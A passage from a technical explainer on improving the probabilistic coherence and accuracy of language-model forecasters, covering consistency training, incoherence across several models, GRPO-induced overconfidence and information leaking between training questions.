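The researchers started with questions from ForecastBench. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related questions, including its opposite and a chain of events in which each implies the next. For example, winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%. Where possible, the cluster also included a set of alternatives, exactly one of which must happen. Another language model removed faulty clusters, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 50 of the remaining ones for each type of relation. The clusters in the final test contained about seven questions on average. Only 369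 of the 1,587 original questions had a usable set of alternatives.

GPT-5.1 then searched the web and answered each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the cluster and answered yes or no to each question. The new forecast for each question was the probability Qwen gave to the word "yes" divided by the total it gave to "yes" and "no".

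They trained the smaller model on questions published between March 2025 and mid-February 2026, all of which resolved before March 2026. They chose the best version using questions from March and April, then tested it on questions published between 10 May and 5 July, after both models were released.

On the test questions, the average Brier loss fell by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. It fell by 11% on market questions and 8% on dataset questions. The measures of inconsistency fell by 89% for opposites, 90% for alternatives and 83% for chains. The measures for opposites and alternatives are squared errors, so the contradictions themselves shrank by smaller percentages. The sum of the probabilities in a set of alternatives typically differed from 1 by 0.47 before the repair and by 0.15 afterwards.

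The gain in accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.0012). But the researchers resampled questions separately, even ones that differed only in their end dates, so they probably underestimated the uncertainty.

They also tried other repairs and versions of their model with one part removed. The table shows percentage changes from GPT-5.1's first forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements:

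| Method | Brier loss | Contradictions among opposites and alternatives | Contradictions in chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3 | −86 | −83 |
| Projection | −2.8 | −100 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1, told to obey the constraints, without reasons | +4.0 | −100 | −100 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasons | −5.8 | −18 | −2 |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6 | −42 | −53 |
| Trained model without reasons | −2.7 | −82 | −79 |
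| Trained model without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7 | −52 | −37 |
| Trained model shown ten answers to one question instead of a cluster | −8.9 | −58 | −50 |

Projection removed every contradiction but improved accuracy only slightly. The theorem didn't guarantee this gain, because the researchers scored only the original question in each cluster. GPT-5.1 could also make its answers perfectly consistent when told to, but they became less accurate.

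The reasons made a large difference to accuracy. Without them, the trained model was almost as consistent but gained only 2.7% in accuracy. But part of this benefit could come from leaked information. The forecaster's searches were limited to pages dated before each question's publication, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found that such filters can be unreliable. If some of GPT-5.1's reasons contained later news, a model trained on outcomes could learn to rely on them.

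The results are weaker evidence that agreement itself makes forecasts more accurate. The model trained without a penalty for contradictions was as accurate as the full version, and so was the one that was given ten answers to the same question instead of a cluster. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 forecasts was not significantly less accurate either. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from learning to weigh reasons and from having several attempts at a question. The penalty made the answers much more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy.

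One reason projection does poorly is that, for a single question and its opposite, it gives both answers equal influence, although one is usually less reliable. A coherent forecaster gets the same Brier loss on a question and its opposite, but GPT-5.1's loss was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the opposites. The trained model's losses were 0.138 and 0.141, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only three kinds of logical relation and is too resource-intensive to apply to large numbers of related questions. The method would not link the election to the ten policies, because that relation is statistical, not logical.

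### What the training loss rewards

The researchers trained the model to minimise a nearly equal mix of three terms: the Brier loss on the original questions, a penalty for contradictions, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's first forecasts. Each term affects honesty differently.

The penalty for contradictions is harmless in theory. Let p be the list of true probabilities, q the reported list, C(q) the penalty and λ its weight. If every question has a Brier score, the expected loss from the first two terms is, apart from a constant,

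(q₁ − p₁)² + … + (qₙ − pₙ)² + λC(q).

Neither part can be negative, and both are zero when q equals p, because the true probabilities are coherent. An honest report is therefore optimal for any weight, and the Brier terms make it the only optimal report.

Adding the Brier score fixes the problem with rewarding coherence alone. If the total loss is the average Brier loss plus the average squared contradiction, the honest but careless forecaster from the previous section loses only 0.002 more than the ideal, while the coherent but false one loses 0.108 more.

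The penalty distorts reports if the assumed relation is wrong. Suppose a trainer treats three outcomes as the only possibilities, but there is a 0.1 probability that none of them happens. The true probabilities then add up to 0.9. If the trainer adds the squared difference between the sum of the reports and 1 to the three Brier losses, the forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting each probability 0.025 too high.

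The pull towards earlier forecasts changes the best report even when every relation is correct. If the Brier loss has weight w and the squared distance from an earlier forecast f has weight v, the best report is

(wp + vf)/(w + v).

If the Brier loss and the pull toward the earlier forecast have equal weights, a model that concludes the probability is 0.8 should report 0.7 when the earlier forecast was 0.6. The pull was weaker in this experiment because the researchers averaged it over all the questions but averaged the Brier loss over only the originals. In a cluster of seven, the model's best report would be about 0.77, ignoring the penalty for contradictions.

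The pull towards GPT-5.1's first forecasts is useful, though, because the invented questions have no recorded outcomes. Suppose the original event has a probability of 0.5 and its two alternatives have 0.4 and 0.1. Swapping the alternatives' probabilities would create no contradiction and add no Brier loss. Only the pull indicates which alternative should get 0.4. If GPT-5.1 had the two the wrong way round, nothing in the loss would directly correct the mistake.

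A trainer can sometimes deduce the missing answers. If the original event happened, for instance, none of its alternatives did. But if the trainer scores the alternatives only in those cases, they will all have resolved no, so the model does best by giving each one a probability of 0. Here again, the weight depends on the outcome. Opposites don't have this problem, because the answer to the original question always settles them.

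### Systems made of several models

An AI system may also split linked questions among several models, so that no model sees the whole set. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which four models each estimate the chance that the year's largest stock market flotation by a US AI start-up will come from a different one of four sectors. Exactly one sector must be right, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.5.

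Kotawala measures such contradictions by the compositional residual, which is the distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent list. The residual is 0.75 in the flotation example and 0.17 in the example with three candidates. In the latter, projection lowers the summed Brier loss by the square of the residual, 0.03.

If constraints apply only within each model's own questions, the combined answers are coherent whenever each model's answers are. Kotawala proves that if a constraint further restricts the answers across models, the models can each give coherent answers that contradict each other.

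To measure how often this happens, Kotawala used 469 groups of linked questions and four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Every model answered every question, and projection made each model's answers coherent. Kotawala then chose a model at random for each question and combined the chosen answers, repeating this four times per group. Because each model's own answers were coherent, any contradiction in the combined answers must have come from mixing the models.

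The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of sets of alternatives, 66% of pairs of opposites, 43% of groups that included "A or B", and 33% of groups that included "A and B". Differences between the models explained only part of this incoherence. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the four models, 22% to 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the type of question.

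A more capable panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, reduced the average residual from 0.118 to 0.072. But incoherence was no less frequent, and still affected 98% of the sets of alternatives.

Averaging all four models' answers would avoid the contradictions, because an average of coherent lists is coherent. But every model would then have to answer every question, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. Kotawala tested cheaper remedies on sets of alternatives:

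| Remedy | Average residual before | Average residual after | Sets still above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each model search results | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each model about the alternatives | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Ask another language model to combine the answers | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Projection | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

Search results didn't help, probably because they gave each model more evidence about its own outcome without showing how the outcomes were related. The next two remedies helped on average but made some sets worse. The comparison favours projection because Kotawala gave it the exact constraints, while the language models had to infer them from the text.

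An advanced reasoning model that could repeatedly consult the other models produced no contradictions in 200 tests, but it needed about 6.7 calls per question instead of one.

Projection also made most of the combined forecasts more accurate. It lowered the average Brier loss by 0.014 for opposites, 0.008 for groups with "A and B" and 0.005 for alternatives. For groups with "A or B", the loss rose by 0.003 (p = 0.07). Kotawala attributes the increase to questions whose recorded answers broke the assumed logic, a case the theorem excludes.

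How much projection helps in practice depends on how people use the forecasts. A bettor who divided money among the outcomes in proportion to the combined probabilities gained 0.168 nats per bet from projection. A bettor whose method already made the probabilities coherent gained 0.006 nats, which was not significantly different from zero.

The residual can be zero even when the models' forecasts rest on contradictory assumptions. Suppose one model gives A a 0.8 chance of winning the election. Another forecasts the ten policies using an unreported 0.3 chance that A wins, so it gives each policy 0.34. Any eleven probabilities for these events are coherent, so the residual is zero.

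### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train forecasters by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. A proper score is a natural reward, but the training method can undo the score's incentive for honest forecasts.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news, read articles and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. Each forecast gave probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes and was rewarded with the negative of its Brier loss, with small deductions for bad formatting. All the forecasts for an event share one outcome, so they are strongly linked, but adding up their scores still rewards an honest probability on each date.

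The training set contained 1,028 events from Polymarket, with 3,965 combinations of event and date. On 230 later events, the Brier loss fell from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome given the highest probability was correct in 51% of forecasts, up from 42%. Giving every outcome the same probability would produce a loss of 0.771. A version trained on only one date per event had a loss of 0.668.

To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues gave different models the articles it had found before and after training. The articles found after training improved forecasts by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

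The training method was a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. This subtraction doesn't change which answers the training favours on average. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can make an honest forecaster overconfident.

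Suppose a model correctly believes that an event has a probability of 0.8, and its two sampled answers are 0.79 and 0.81. The Brier losses are:

| Answer | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.0441 | 0.6241 |
| 0.81 | 0.0361 | 0.6561 |

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and training compares two forecasts, 0.81 and 0.79, by Brier score. If the event happens, 0.81 scores better by 0.008. If it doesn't, 0.79 scores better by 0.032. The first case is four times as likely, but the second difference is four times as large, so they cancel out and the model stays at 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the differences equal. The higher forecast is then better by the same amount four times as often, so training pushes the model above 0.8.

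The same argument applies to any forecast as long as the sampled answers are close together, so a model whose own estimate is 0.8 keeps moving its forecast towards 1. Log scores have the same problem. Dividing by the standard deviation in effect replaces either proper score with the improper rule from the die example.

According to Ye and colleagues, Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec showed in 2025 that dividing by the standard deviation can cause overconfidence on yes/no questions. Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several outcomes. The division has the same effect as first dividing each outcome's probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. With more than two outcomes, this can make forecasts too extreme, too cautious or biased towards particular outcomes.

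In their experiments, the forecasts became too extreme. Models trained with the extra step got steadily worse Brier and log scores than those trained without it. The outcome they rated most likely was still correct about as often, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Rewards for groups of answers

Ye and colleagues' model gives probabilities for all the outcomes together, so the probabilities within one forecast can't contradict each other. But its reward doesn't depend on whether forecasts for separate events agree. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding groups of related answers instead of single ones. Their main model was far more coherent when it was given related questions together, so they think training could encourage models to consider related events before answering a single question.

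They propose a reward that rises as the guaranteed profit from a Dutch book falls. A computer can calculate that profit exactly, whereas a second model trained to judge consistency might add its own errors. They haven't tested the idea. Used alone, the reward would have the weakness described in the previous section. Like the penalty for contradictions, it keeps honesty uniquely optimal if the trainer adds it to a strictly proper score for every question.

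### When one training question answers another

Linked questions also cause a problem in training, because a model can learn the answer to one question and use it on another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" From the election result, the model can infer who won the primary of the winner's party.

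In the election example, suppose A won and the trainer then asks the model to forecast the policies as if the election had not yet happened. The correct answer for each is 0.5, but a model that has information about A's win scores best by reporting 0.9. The proper score is working as intended, since 0.9 is the right probability given the result. But the model learns to forecast the policies given A's win, when the trainer wanted the probabilities from before the election.

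The habit makes forecasts of new events worse. If each candidate has an even chance of winning the next election but the model treats that election as settled too, its expected loss on each policy is 0.41 instead of 0.25.

Training on the questions in date order ensures that the model learns only about events that came before each question. But by the time it reaches a question about December, it has already learned what happened in November, so it only practises forecasting a short way ahead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues would prefer a method that discourages models from memorising events, but they don't offer one.

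Yuan and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both tested their models on later events than those used for training. This prevents training answers from leaking directly into the test, but answers can still leak between questions within the training set. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on a year of questions twice in shuffled order, so it could learn an outcome from one question and use it on an earlier, related one. Training on the same event at several dates creates a similar risk, because the model may memorize the outcome and use it when the event appears again. Neither paper measures how much these leaks affected the forecasts.
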